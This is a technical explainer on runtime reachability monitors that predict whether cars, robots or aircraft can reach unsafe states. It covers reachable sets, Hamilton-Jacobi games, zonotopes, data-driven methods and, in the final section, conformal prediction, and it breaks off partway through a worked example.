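# Predicting whether autonomous systems will reach unsafe states: reachable sets, runtime monitors and their uncertainty

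## Reachable sets, unsafe states and runtime monitors

A runtime reachability monitor is a program that runs alongside an autonomous system, such as a drone, an aircraft or a car, and predicts whether it can enter an unsafe state within a set time. If so, the monitor raises an alarm, ideally early enough for a simpler and more trusted controller to take over. The subject grew out of control theory and formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove machines correct. Machine learning was added later, mostly because exact methods tend to be too slow to run on board a vehicle.

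### States, dynamics and the unsafe set

The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine how it moves next. For a car heading towards a stationary obstacle on a straight road, the state consists of the gap d to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. While the car brakes, the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate a, the braking deceleration. Suppose that a is between 6 and 8 m/s², but its exact value is unknown. The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter, here every state with d ≤ 0.

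*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) gives the general case as dx/dt = f(x, w). The rate of change of the state x depends on x and on a disturbance w, an outside input known only to stay inside a given set W. For the car, w is the braking strength and W is the interval from 6 to 8.

One equation of this sort rarely suffices. The braking rule, left to run, would bring the car to a halt and then send it backwards, because the speed would go on falling below zero. The model needs another mode, "stopped", in which nothing moves, and a rule for switching into it. A model with a finite number of modes, continuous motion inside each mode and rules for jumping between them is a hybrid automaton. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, build it from these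 parts:

- a list of modes and a list of continuous variables;
- the permitted starting states;
- a flow for each mode, meaning the differential equation that applies there;
- transitions between modes, each with a guard (the condition for the jump) and a reset (any sudden change that the jump makes to the variables);
- an invariant for each mode, the condition that must hold for the system to remain in it.

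In the car, the "braking" mode has the invariant v ≥ 0, and the guard on the transition to "stopped" is v = 0. The full state includes the mode because two cars at the same speed and distance will move differently if only one is braking.

### Reachable sets

A system's reachable set contains every state it can reach from its possible starting states under any admissible disturbance, either at a given time or at any moment up to that time. For example, if a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 6 to 8 m/s², after one second it has travelled 16 to 17 m and slowed to 12 to 14 m/s. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its initial speed and a is its deceleration. This gives 25 m with the strongest braking and 33.3 m with the weakest, so the car could hit an obstacle 30 m ahead but not one 35 m ahead.

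Even a large number of random simulations can miss a safety violation. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a hybrid automaton with four modes, three variables and a small disturbance. Of 5,000 runs from random starting points, only 6 entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

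The reachable set usually can't be computed exactly either. No algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid systems in general, and Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that this holds even for systems with only three variables, each changing at a constant rate within each region. Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. For the car after one second, an easy choice is the rectangle with distances from 16 to 17 m and speeds from 12 to 14 m/s. It contains the state "17 m travelled, now at 12 m/s", which the car can't reach because slowing to 12 m/s requires full braking for the whole second, and that leaves the car at 16 m.

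The extra states do not invalidate a proof of safety, because if the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true reachable set. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may or may not be able to reach them. A crude tool that returned stopping distances of 24 to 36 m would still correctly show that the vehicle stops before an obstacle at 40 m, but it would raise an alarm about the one at 35 m. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example. Their analysis proved that one setting of an automated insulin pump keeps the patient's blood glucose below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. It could not prove this for another setting, but that does not show that the patient's glucose would exceed the limit.

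A prediction also needs a horizon, the length of time it covers. With the weakest brakes, the car hits the obstacle at 30 m after about 2.3 seconds, still moving at 6.3 m/s. A monitor with a two-second horizon would predict that the car travels at most 28 m, so it would raise no alarm. After those two seconds, the car could be 2 m from the obstacle and moving at 8 m/s, and even the strongest brakes would need 4 m to stop it.

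### Working backwards from the unsafe set

We can also work backward from the unsafe set. The backward reachable set contains all the states from which the system can reach the unsafe set within the horizon. For the braking car, it contains every gap up to v²/12, provided that the horizon is long enough for the car to stop. This limit is 8.3 m at 10 m/s, 33.3 m at 20 m/s and 75 m at 30 m/s. Once the formula is known, the check during driving is a single comparison between the current gap and v²/12.

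The same expression sits inside a published safety rule for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive the minimum distance that a car must keep from the car in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a_accel is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a_min,brake or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than a_max,brake. If the formula gives a negative value, the required distance is zero. With a stationary obstacle and no response time, the formula reduces to v²/(2 a_min,brake), or v²/12 in the example. A response time of half a second at a steady 20 m/s adds 10 m.

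Papers define "backward reachable set" differently. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the term only for states that lead to the target at exactly the end of the horizon, and uses "backward reachable tube" for states that lead there at any time within it. Safety analysis needs the tube, because a collision can happen before the horizon ends. Many other papers use "set" for both.

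The definitions also differ in what they assume about control, which changes what an alarm means. Bansal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a controller tries to keep the system out of the unsafe set and a disturbance, which can respond instantly to the controller, tries to push it in. The backward reachable set then contains only the states from which the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set despite the best possible control. In their example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, with one controlled and the other treated as the adversary. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same definition. By contrast, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, ask whether the system as it stands can reach an unsafe state.

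For a car that is already braking fully, the two definitions agree, because full braking is the best available control. They differ for a car whose usual controller brakes gently, say at 3 m/s². That car needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it will hit an obstacle 50 m ahead unless it makes an emergency stop. This state is in the backward reachable set as Bortolussi and colleagues define it, but not under the game definition. A monitor built on the game definition has to raise its alarm before the state enters the set, because once it is inside, no fallback is guaranteed to keep the car safe.

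### Before, during or after

Verification at design time covers a whole region of starting states, often over a long or unlimited horizon, and engineers can let it run for hours. For the braking car, it might establish that no collision follows from any speed up to 30 m/s if the gap is at least 80 m. That result is of little help to a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, which is outside the verified region. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that even if a system is certified before deployment as safe with probability 0.99, the current run may fall in the remaining 0.01.

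An ordinary runtime monitor watches the current run, but it typically reports a violation, such as the car's crash, only after it has happened. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, call this the main limitation of runtime verification for robots. Their tool reuses a design-time model to restrict the futures that a monitor has to consider. It can then sometimes report that a violation has become unavoidable before it occurs, or that the requirement is already certain to hold. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

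A predictive monitor makes predictions over a short horizon from the current state or recent observations, and it must finish each one before the next check is due. Bortolussi and colleagues report computation times on the order of milliseconds for their monitor. It uses a neural network trained on states labelled by an oracle, a slow but trusted procedure that is usually a model checker or a simulator.

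A monitor can return a yes/no answer, a set or a number. With the obstacle at 30 m and the car at 20 m/s, a yes/no monitor returns "unsafe set reachable". A set-valued monitor returns the places where the car might be. Althoff and Dolan's *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* tested this approach on a real Cadillac. It computed the road areas that the car and the surrounding traffic could occupy over time, and accepted a planned manoeuvre only if the car's area never overlapped the traffic's. A quantitative monitor returns a margin or a probability. The worst-case margin here is 30 − 33.3 = −3.3 m. If every brake strength between 6 and 8 m/s² is equally likely, the probability of a collision is one in three, because the car hits the obstacle only if the brakes deliver less than about 6.7 m/s².

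The yes/no label discards most of this information. It is the same for an obstacle at 33 m, which the car would hit only with the very weakest brakes, as for one at 10 m, which the car cannot avoid. Unlike the label and the set, the probability depends on an assumption about how brake strengths are distributed.

### Requirements over time

"Never touch the obstacle" is the simplest kind of requirement. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for richer ones, built from inequalities on the state and from operators that refer to time. Two short formulas show how it works:

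G[0,4] (d ≥ 2)

F[0,3] (v ≤ 1)

G stands for "always" and F for "eventually", and the brackets give the time window in seconds. The G formula means "keep at least 2 m from the obstacle for the next four seconds", and the F formula means "slow to 1 m/s or less at some moment in the next three seconds". Lindemann and colleagues used an "always" formula to require a simulated F-16 fighter to stay at or above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds.

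A trajectory's robustness measures by how much it satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation. For the inequality d ≥ 2, the robustness at any instant is d − 2. "Always" takes the minimum over the window, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" flips the sign.

With the obstacle at 35 m and the weakest brakes, the car stops after 33.3 m, leaving a gap of 1.67 m, so the robustness of the G formula is 1.67 − 2 = −0.33. The car avoids a collision but violates the requirement. With the strongest brakes, the gap is 10 m and the robustness is +8. When the future is uncertain in this way and no probabilities are given, Cairoli and colleagues take the lowest robustness over all possible trajectories, here −0.33. The robustness of the F formula is −1 with the weakest brakes, because the car is still doing 2 m/s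 after three seconds, and +1 with the strongest. Joining the two formulas with "and" would mean taking the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second, so the size of a compound formula's robustness depends on the choice of units, though its sign does not.

Robustness is closely related to the quantity that the game-based methods compute. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) starts from a function that is zero or negative inside the failure set and positive outside it, commonly the signed distance to the set, and takes the function's minimum along the trajectory. This minimum measures how close the trajectory comes to failure, and it is the robustness of the formula "always stay outside the unsafe set".

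### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A missed alarm occurs when the monitor predicts safety but the system reaches, or can reach, the unsafe set. A false alarm occurs when the monitor predicts danger but the system does not or cannot reach that set. Missed alarms can lead to crashes, while false alarms cause needless emergency stops and eventually frustrate the operator.

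Papers name these errors inconsistently. Bortolussi and colleagues call a state "positive" if an unsafe state is reachable from it, so a missed alarm is a false negative. Cairoli and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the Bortolussi paper, call a state "positive" if it satisfies the safety requirement, so a missed alarm is a false positive. A low "false positive rate" may therefore mean that a monitor rarely misses danger or that it rarely raises false alarms, depending on the paper's definitions.

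The phrase "or can reach" creates another ambiguity. With the obstacle at 30 m, an alarm is correct by the reachability standard because a collision is possible. But if brake strengths are spread evenly, two stops in three end without a collision, and scoring the monitor by recorded outcomes counts those alarms as false. Error rates measured against a reachability oracle are therefore not comparable with error rates measured against recorded outcomes.

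### Two sources of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty in a monitor's predictions is about the world, such as the grip of the tyres, a gust of wind or what the driver ahead will do. One can describe this uncertainty with bounds, such as the range from 6 to 8 m/s², or with a probability distribution over trajectories, as Lindemann and colleagues do.

Bounds give firm conclusions, but someone has to choose them, and the conclusions may fail if the bounds are wrong. UN Regulation 13-H, the braking rule for passenger cars published on EUR-Lex, requires a mean deceleration of at least 6.43 m/s² from 100 km/h with cold brakes, and 5.76 m/s² in a test at higher speed. At 5.76 m/s², the example car would stop in 34.7 m, about 30 cm short of the obstacle at 35 m. But after repeated heavy braking, the regulation accepts 4.82 m/s². The car would then need 41.5 m to stop, so the proof that it cannot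 reach the obstacle no longer holds, even though every step of the calculation is still correct.

Bounds on the behavior of other road users are even harder to set. Under Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' rule, a car following another at 20 m/s with no response time needs a gap of 8.3 m if the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the car in front could stop instantly, the gap grows to 33.3 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that assuming the extreme case everywhere would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values. Althoff and Dolan assume that other drivers obey the traffic rules until the system detects a violation, and they promise only that their car will not cause a crash.

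The predictor can also make errors that have nothing to do with the road or the brakes. Suppose a neural network has learned the boundary of the backward reachable set as v²/13 instead of v²/12. At 20 m/s it places the boundary at 30.8 m and labels an obstacle at 32 m safe, although the car would hit it if the brakes were weak. More training data may reduce this kind of error, but it can't show how well the brakes will grip on a particular stop. To bound the predictor's errors, researchers mostly use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's errors on held-out examples to limit its next one.

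How well the two sources can be separated depends on the monitor's design. Bortolussi and colleagues compare their network's labels with those of an oracle that already accounts for every admissible behaviour of the model, so any disagreement is the network's error alone. Lindemann and colleagues compare forecast trajectories with the ones that occurred. If a forecast puts the car 3 m short of where it stopped, the network may be poor or the brakes may have been weak that day, and one cannot tell which from the size of the error.

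## Guaranteed reachable sets and the monitors that compute them

The braking car's backward reachable set has a formula, but for most systems engineers have to compute the sets numerically, in one of two ways. Set propagation starts from the states the system may be in now and carries the whole set forward in short time steps. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes a safety margin for every state. Both methods cover every admissible future. Computing time rises with the number of state variables, much faster for Hamilton-Jacobi methods than for set propagation.

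### Boxes

The simplest way to store a set is as a box, with one interval for each state variable. After one second of braking from 20 m/s, the car's box covers positions from 16 to 17 m and speeds from 12 to 14 m/s. In the next second, the car travels at least 12 − 4 = 8 m and at most 14 − 3 = 11 m, and it slows by 6 to 8 m/s. The new box covers positions from 24 to 28 m and speeds from 4 to 8 m/s.

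Weaker braking always leaves the car farther along and faster, so the two extreme runs bound all the others and these limits are exact. Systems with this property are called monotone. Althoff and Dolan use monotonicity to predict where other vehicles may be, which takes their program a few hundredths of a second.

For most systems, a program that encloses the reachable set in an upright box at every step overestimates the set, and the error can grow quickly. Suppose that the state has two variables and that each time step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin, roughly as an undamped oscillation does to position and velocity. Start with an upright square with sides of length 2. After one step its corners lie on the axes, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of 2√2, or about 2.83. The next step rotates this larger box, and the program encloses the result in a still larger one.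 After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is the original square again, but the sides of the computed box are (√2)⁸ = 16 times as long. Shorter steps increase the error in this example. With sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees, the sides grow by a factor of about 72.

A box records the range of each variable but not how the variables are related, so the bounds computed from it can be too wide. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If x lies between 2 and 6, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −4 and 4, although x − x is always zero.

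### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps those relations. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p : every β_i lies between −1 and 1 }

In the interval example, x becomes 4 + 2β. Subtracting x from itself gives exactly zero because both copies contain the same β. The square is centred at the origin and has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Propagating a linear system takes only two operations:

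- A linear map L turns the zonotope into another zonotope, with centre Lc and generators Lg₁, …, Lg_p.
- The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For two zonotopes, the program adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators.

If the state follows x(k+1) = A x(k) + w(k), with each disturbance w(k) in a zonotope W, the reachable set obeys R(k+1) = A R(k) ⊕ W, where ⊕ is the Minkowski sum. Without disturbance, the turned square has generators (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and after eight steps the generators match those of the original square, so the set has not grown. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each variable at every step, the set extends 1.97 from the centre along each axis after the full turn, instead of 1. This result is exact, whereas the boxes reached 16 even without a disturbance.

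Zonotopes also work well with many variables. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners but needs only ten generators. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the time needed to apply a linear map grows exponentially with the number of variables for a list of corners, but only polynomially for a zonotope.

The list of generators does grow. The square starts with two and gains two at each step, so it has 18 after eight steps. A long-running program has to occasionally replace the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. This keeps the guarantee but brings back some of the excess that zonotopes were meant to avoid.

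### The Hamilton-Jacobi game

Hamilton-Jacobi methods start from the current margin h(x), such as the signed distance to the unsafe set. For the car, h is simply the gap d. The value function V(x, τ) is the smallest margin that will occur in the next τ seconds if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly:

V(x, τ) = max over u, min over w, of the smallest h(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ

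Here u is the control and w is the disturbance. From any state where V is positive, some control strategy keeps the system safe whatever the disturbance. The remaining states form the game's backward reachable set.

Trying every strategy is out of the question. The value function, however, satisfies a differential equation:

∂V/∂τ = min{ 0, max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w) }, with V(x, 0) = h(x)

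The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the margin changes as the system moves. At a horizon of zero, the margin is the current distance. A longer horizon may include a closer approach, but it still includes all the earlier ones, so V can't increase as τ grows. The zero in the equation enforces this.

The braking car shows the equation at work. Let the controller choose a brake effort u between 0 and 1, and let the brakes deliver a deceleration of u·w, with w between 6 and 8 m/s². The best control is u = 1 and the worst disturbance is w = 6. Until the car stops, at τ = v/6, the solution is

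V = d − vτ + 3τ²

We can check this using the gradient of V, whose components are 1 for the gap and −τ for the speed. The gap changes at rate −v and the speed at rate −6, so ∇V · f = −v + 6τ, which is also the derivative of V with respect to τ. For horizons beyond the stopping time, V stays at d − v²/12.

At a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, V falls to zero at a horizon of about 2.3 seconds and settles at −3.3, the worst-case margin from the earlier example. At a gap of 35 m, V settles at +1.7.

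Replacing the maximum over u with a particular controller's choices gives the margin for that controller. The gentle controller, which brakes at 3 m/s², has a long-run margin of d − v²/6. At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, this margin is −16.7 m, while the value of the game is +16.7 m.

A third question is whether a collision has become unavoidable. The game does not answer it, because its disturbance always chooses the weakest brakes. One has to let the disturbance help, which gives d − v²/16. At 20 m/s the three calculations divide the road as follows:

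| Gap to the obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 25 m or less | Collision, even with full braking and the strongest brakes |
| Over 25 m, up to 33.3 m | Full braking may fail, depending on the brakes |
| Over 33.3 m, up to 66.7 m | The gentle controller crashes; full braking is safe |
| Over 66.7 m | The gentle controller stops in time |

"No controller can avoid a collision" is therefore true only up to 25 m. Between 25 m and 33.3 m, a controller may avoid a collision, but none can guarantee it.

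For most systems the equation has no closed-form solution, so the usual method is numerical and stores V on a grid. With 100 points per axis, the car's two variables need 10⁴ points. Six variables need 10¹², or eight terabytes for a single copy of V at eight bytes per point. Althoff and Dolan cite this exponential growth in explaining why they did not use the method for their Cadillac, whose model has seven variables. The grid also introduces numerical errors, so a careful user leaves some margin above zero.

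Once the table exists, a monitor only has to look up the current state. A precomputed table suits a fixed unsafe set, such as the ground below an aircraft, better than traffic, where the unsafe set keeps changing. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but the approximation needs its own check.

### Verifying a car's plans on the road

Althoff and Dolan's system, which they published in 2014, uses set propagation and recomputes everything for each new plan. The equations of a car are not linear, so the zonotope recursion does not apply to them directly. For each time step of 0.01 seconds, the program does the following:

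1. It replaces the equations with linear ones that are accurate near the planned trajectory, and assumes a set that should contain the resulting error.
2. It moves the zonotope to the end of the step with the linear equations.
3. It takes the convex hull of the old and new zonotopes, the smallest set without dents that contains both. It then enlarges the hull to cover curved paths between the two instants, the disturbances and the assumed error.
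4. It calculates how large the linearisation error could be anywhere in this set. If the assumption in step 1 was too small, it stops and rejects the plan.
5. It projects the set onto the road and adds the length and width of the car.

Steps 1 and 4 are needed because the error depends on the size of the reachable set, which in turn depends on the error. The program guesses the current error set by enlarging the one from the previous time step by a factor of 1.8, then checks the guess. A bad guess can therefore cause a false alarm but not a missed one.

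A new plan must also end with a manoeuvre that stops the car in a safe place. Until the program approves the new plan, the car follows the old one, which ends the same way. This keeps the car out of states from which a collision is inevitable, and gives it a safe plan to follow if the calculation is slow or fails.

The test took place on a former steel site in Pittsburgh. The Cadillac drove a double lane change at 7.5 m/s, 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the two other cars were simulated. The calculation for a 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor.

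The program approved the manoeuvre when the oncoming car was 110 to 120 m away but rejected it at 85 to 95 m, so the Cadillac kept to its earlier plan of stopping behind the obstacle. In another scenario, the oncoming car left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The program dropped its assumption that this driver would stay in lane and verified that the Cadillac could brake to a stop before the other car could reach it.

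### What the guarantee depends on

The safety argument behind such a monitor has four premises:

- The model, together with its uncertainty, covers everything that the real system can do.
- Every disturbance stays within its assumed bounds.
- The starting set contains the true current state.
- The computation finishes before the system needs the answer.

If all the premises hold and the computed sets don't intersect the unsafe set, the system can't reach the unsafe set within the horizon. This conclusion follows logically, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute a premise.

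Althoff and Dolan model the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and ignore roll and pitch. The measured turning rate and front-wheel angle differed slightly from the model's predictions, partly because the model omits actuator delay. They suggest covering the mismatch by adding large enough disturbances to the model. This is reasonable, but test drives can't prove that the disturbances are large enough, because a later drive could still exceed them. Their own drives covered one manoeuvre at one speed, and they expect more variation in other places and weather. The car's interface also did not yet accept acceleration commands, so the drives tested steering but not braking, which every fallback plan relies on.

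The proof also assumes that every sensor reading stays within a noise bound. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan set this bound at three standard deviations of the manufacturer's specified noise, which should contain 99.7% of readings. If a sensor gave one independent reading every 0.01 seconds, a 7.5-second manoeuvre would involve 750 readings, and the chance that all of them stay within the bound would be little more than one in ten. The car is probably much safer than this figure suggests, because the reachable set allows for the worst noise at every moment and a single stray reading will rarely push the car out of it. But the proof, taken literally, often does not apply. Althoff and Dolan propose widening a bound whenever a test drive exceeds it, though wider bounds make the reachable sets larger and so cause more plans to be rejected. They also allow bounds that hold only with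 a stated probability, such as 99.999%, in which case the safety guarantee is probabilistic as well.

The program does not need exact measurements of the starting state. It can start from a set of possible states, with a worst-case interval for any quantity that the car does not measure, such as the angle at which it slips sideways. However, widening this set does not account for a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user. Without that assumption, the program would have to include a hypothetical pedestrian in every blind spot.

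For a long time, the main practical objection was to the premise about computing time. Yel, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Assured runtime monitoring and planning*, call reachability analysis a powerful tool for motion planning that is hard to deploy at runtime, especially for systems with many state variables. Althoff and Dolan's 4.2 seconds is fast enough for a planned lane change but too slow if a child steps into the street, when the car needs a result within about 0.1 seconds.

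### Meeting a deadline

One response is to do the verification in advance. Althoff and Dolan planned to store verified results for a few typical evasive manoeuvres. Heß, Althoff and Sattel computed reachable sets for short standard movements with adjustable parameters, and joined the movements in an automaton that defines which may follow which. A vehicle can then assemble a manoeuvre from movements whose reachable sets have already been computed. In *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff instead checked each planned trajectory during the drive, arguing that even after grouping similar traffic situations there would be too many to verify beforehand.

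Another approach is to compute a rough answer first and refine it while time remains. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) did this in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* for the Simplex architecture, in which a verified safety controller stands ready to take over from a more capable but unverified one. The switching logic must never let the system enter an unsafe state, but it should also leave the capable controller in charge as much as possible. An online calculation for the current state can be less restrictive than a rule fixed at design time, which has to work for all states.

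Even a method whose results improve with time needs a guaranteed time by which it will have an answer. Lübke and Schupp (2021) point out that earlier online algorithms lacked this guarantee, although many safety-critical systems must know the longest time each task can take, called its worst-case execution time (WCET). *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* makes the number of iterations depend on a single precision setting, so the program can choose the precision that fits the time left before its deadline. On an Infineon XMC4500, a small embedded processor, the lowest bound they obtained was 32.861 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 66 cm. The bound applies only to that processor and algorithm, and a finer precision setting takes longer.

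### Noisy sensors and geofences

The monitor may have to keep recalculating the starting set, because sensor errors accumulate. Finkbeiner and colleagues study this problem for a monitor that processes a stream of measurements. In their example, a factory robot must stay inside a geofence, which is a virtual boundary. The robot estimates its position from measured accelerations, so an error in one reading affects every later estimate.

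The monitor describes each measurement error with two unknown factors between −1 and 1. One represents a calibration offset and stays fixed for the whole run, while the other represents random noise and takes a new value at each reading. The possible positions form a zonotope, and each reading adds a generator to it. Ten readings a second would add 36,000 generators in an hour, so the monitor has to reduce their number regularly.

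The choice of reduction method affects how often the monitor raises a false alarm. On ten simulated runs of 1,000 steps, Finkbeiner and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 2.5% with the best method and 6.6% with the method that replaces the zonotope with a box. In a timing test with at most 50 noise factors, every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

The monitor raises an alarm when more than a chosen fraction of the robot's possible positions along an axis lies beyond the boundary. The paper also proves that if this fraction is at most one half, reduction can't suppress an alarm that the exact zonotope would raise, because it widens the range of positions equally on both sides. The example uses a fraction of 1%. If the boundary is at 4 and the robot's position lies between 3 and 4.005, only about 0.5% of the range is beyond the boundary, so the monitor stays silent although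 the robot may already have crossed it. The guarantee therefore applies to the engineer's alarm rule, which is slightly weaker than a rule that the robot must never cross the boundary.

Fixed reduction methods did much worse in a harder case. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) monitored a simulated five-joint robot arm ten times a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. With the size of the zonotope limited to 150, the best fixed method raised false alarms on 29.68% of the readings that should have caused none. Trying four methods at each step and keeping the tightest result cut this to 1.96%. Looking a few steps ahead, with future readings extrapolated from past ones, cut it to 1.78%.

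The method the program chose most often, about 85% of the time, was one of the worst when used alone, with a false-alarm rate of 39.70%. It depends on a matrix inversion that often fails in long runs. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that an occasional step with another method brings the zonotope back into a shape that suits the main method.

Searching for the best method at each step is slow, so they also trained small neural networks to imitate the search. A single network had a false-alarm rate of 5.08%. The rate fell to 1.79% when three networks voted and the search was used whenever they disagreed. The networks can't cause a missed alarm, because every method they can select returns a set that contains the original. In about 700,000 monitored readings, the researchers found no missed alarms. They judged each alarm against a monitor that never reduces its zonotope, so this result doesn't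 cover sensor errors outside the assumed bounds.

Both monitors track where the robot may be now. To predict a crossing, one would have to propagate their zonotope forward with a model of the robot.

### When there is no model

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) introduced a way to compute guaranteed reachable sets from recordings of a system in motion when no reliable model is available. Alanwar and colleagues extended this method, which keeps every model that could have produced the recordings instead of fitting one model to them.

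A system with one variable illustrates the method. Suppose x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), where a is unknown and w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. In one recording x goes from 2 to 1.7, so a must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. In another it goes from 4 to 3.5, which narrows the range of a that fits both recordings to between 0.85 and 0.9.

For systems with many variables, a becomes a pair of matrices [A B], where B describes the effect of the control input. Alanwar and colleagues compute a set that contains all the matrices consistent with the data:

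M = (X₊ − M_w) · [X₋ ; U₋]†

X₋ and U₋ hold the recorded states and inputs, X₊ holds the states one step later, and M_w contains every possible sequence of noise. The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which takes the place of division. The result is a matrix zonotope, a set of models whose centre and generators are matrices. To get the reachable set, we multiply all these models by all the current states and inputs and add the noise.

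With the two recordings above, the formula gives values of a from 0.84 to 0.90, a slightly wider range than the exact one. An additional constraint on the noise removes the excess but requires more computation. If x is now 10, the set after one step runs from 8.3 to 9.1. If a were known to be 0.88, it would run from 8.7 to 8.9, so not knowing a exactly makes the set four times as wide.

The recordings also have to be varied enough. An observation that starts at x = 0 gives no information about a. In general, the rows of recorded states and inputs must be linearly independent, which one can check from the data. Alanwar and colleagues also have versions of the method for noisy measurements of the state, for polynomial systems and for other nonlinear systems whose rate of variation is bounded.

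Multiplying a set of models by a set of states introduces another kind of excess into the computed set. If a is 0.87 + 0.03β₁ and x is 8.7 + 0.4β₂, the product contains the term 0.012β₁β₂. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent a product of factors, so a program can treat β₁β₂ as an independent factor, which enlarges the set. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a representation that keeps such products. It can also describe nonconvex sets, such as one that bends around an obstacle. The convex hull of such a set may cover the obstacle and cause a false alarm.

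"Exact" in their title means only that the multiplication adds no excess. The set still contains the future states possible under every model that fits the data, not only the true one. As new recordings arrive, the program intersects the new set of models with the old, as with the two ranges for a above, and the reachable sets shrink.

Zhang and colleagues' more precise method is slower than Alanwar and colleagues'. For a linear system with five variables, the first step took 0.022 seconds, compared with 0.006 for the older method. For a polynomial system with only two variables, it took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.004. Zhang and colleagues report only simulations, and they timed only the first step, before the growing sets need any reduction. At two seconds per step, the polynomial version can be used for offline design work but is not yet fast enough to run on a vehicle.

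All these data-driven guarantees depend on a noise bound that the user supplies. Alanwar and colleagues assume that the noise at every step, in the recordings and in operation, lies in a known zonotope. Zhang and colleagues allow a known set of a more general shape that includes zero. Neither method learns the bound from the data, and a bound that is too small can invalidate the guarantee without warning. If the user in the example had assumed noise of at most 0.02, the formula would have returned values of a from 0.864 to 0.876, a narrow range that excludes the true 0.88. Computing the exact range would have exposed the mistake here, because no value of a fits both recordings under that bound. With other recordings, the ranges of a allowed by each one could have overlapped, and this check would have missed the mistake. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so it will eventually exceed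 any finite bound.

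## What conformal prediction guarantees about a monitor

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on held-out examples to compute a bound on its next error. The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The user does not have to supply a noise bound, the predictor can be any neural network, and its errors can have any distribution. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, and it is easy to mistake for a stronger one.

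### The algorithm and its proof

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration examples separate from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure, which for a monitor runs as follows:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data.
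2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when a prediction fits badly, and a miscoverage level δ, the allowed probability that the bound fails.
3. Compute the score on each of K calibration examples that the predictor has never seen, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply K + 1 by 1 − δ and round up to get a whole number p. The bound C is the p-th smallest score, or infinity if p is larger than K.

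Suppose that a network predicts a car's stopping distance. The dangerous error is a stop that turns out longer than predicted, so the score is the actual distance minus the predicted one. An engineer records 19 more stops and gets these errors, in metres:

−1.9, −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.1, 3.4

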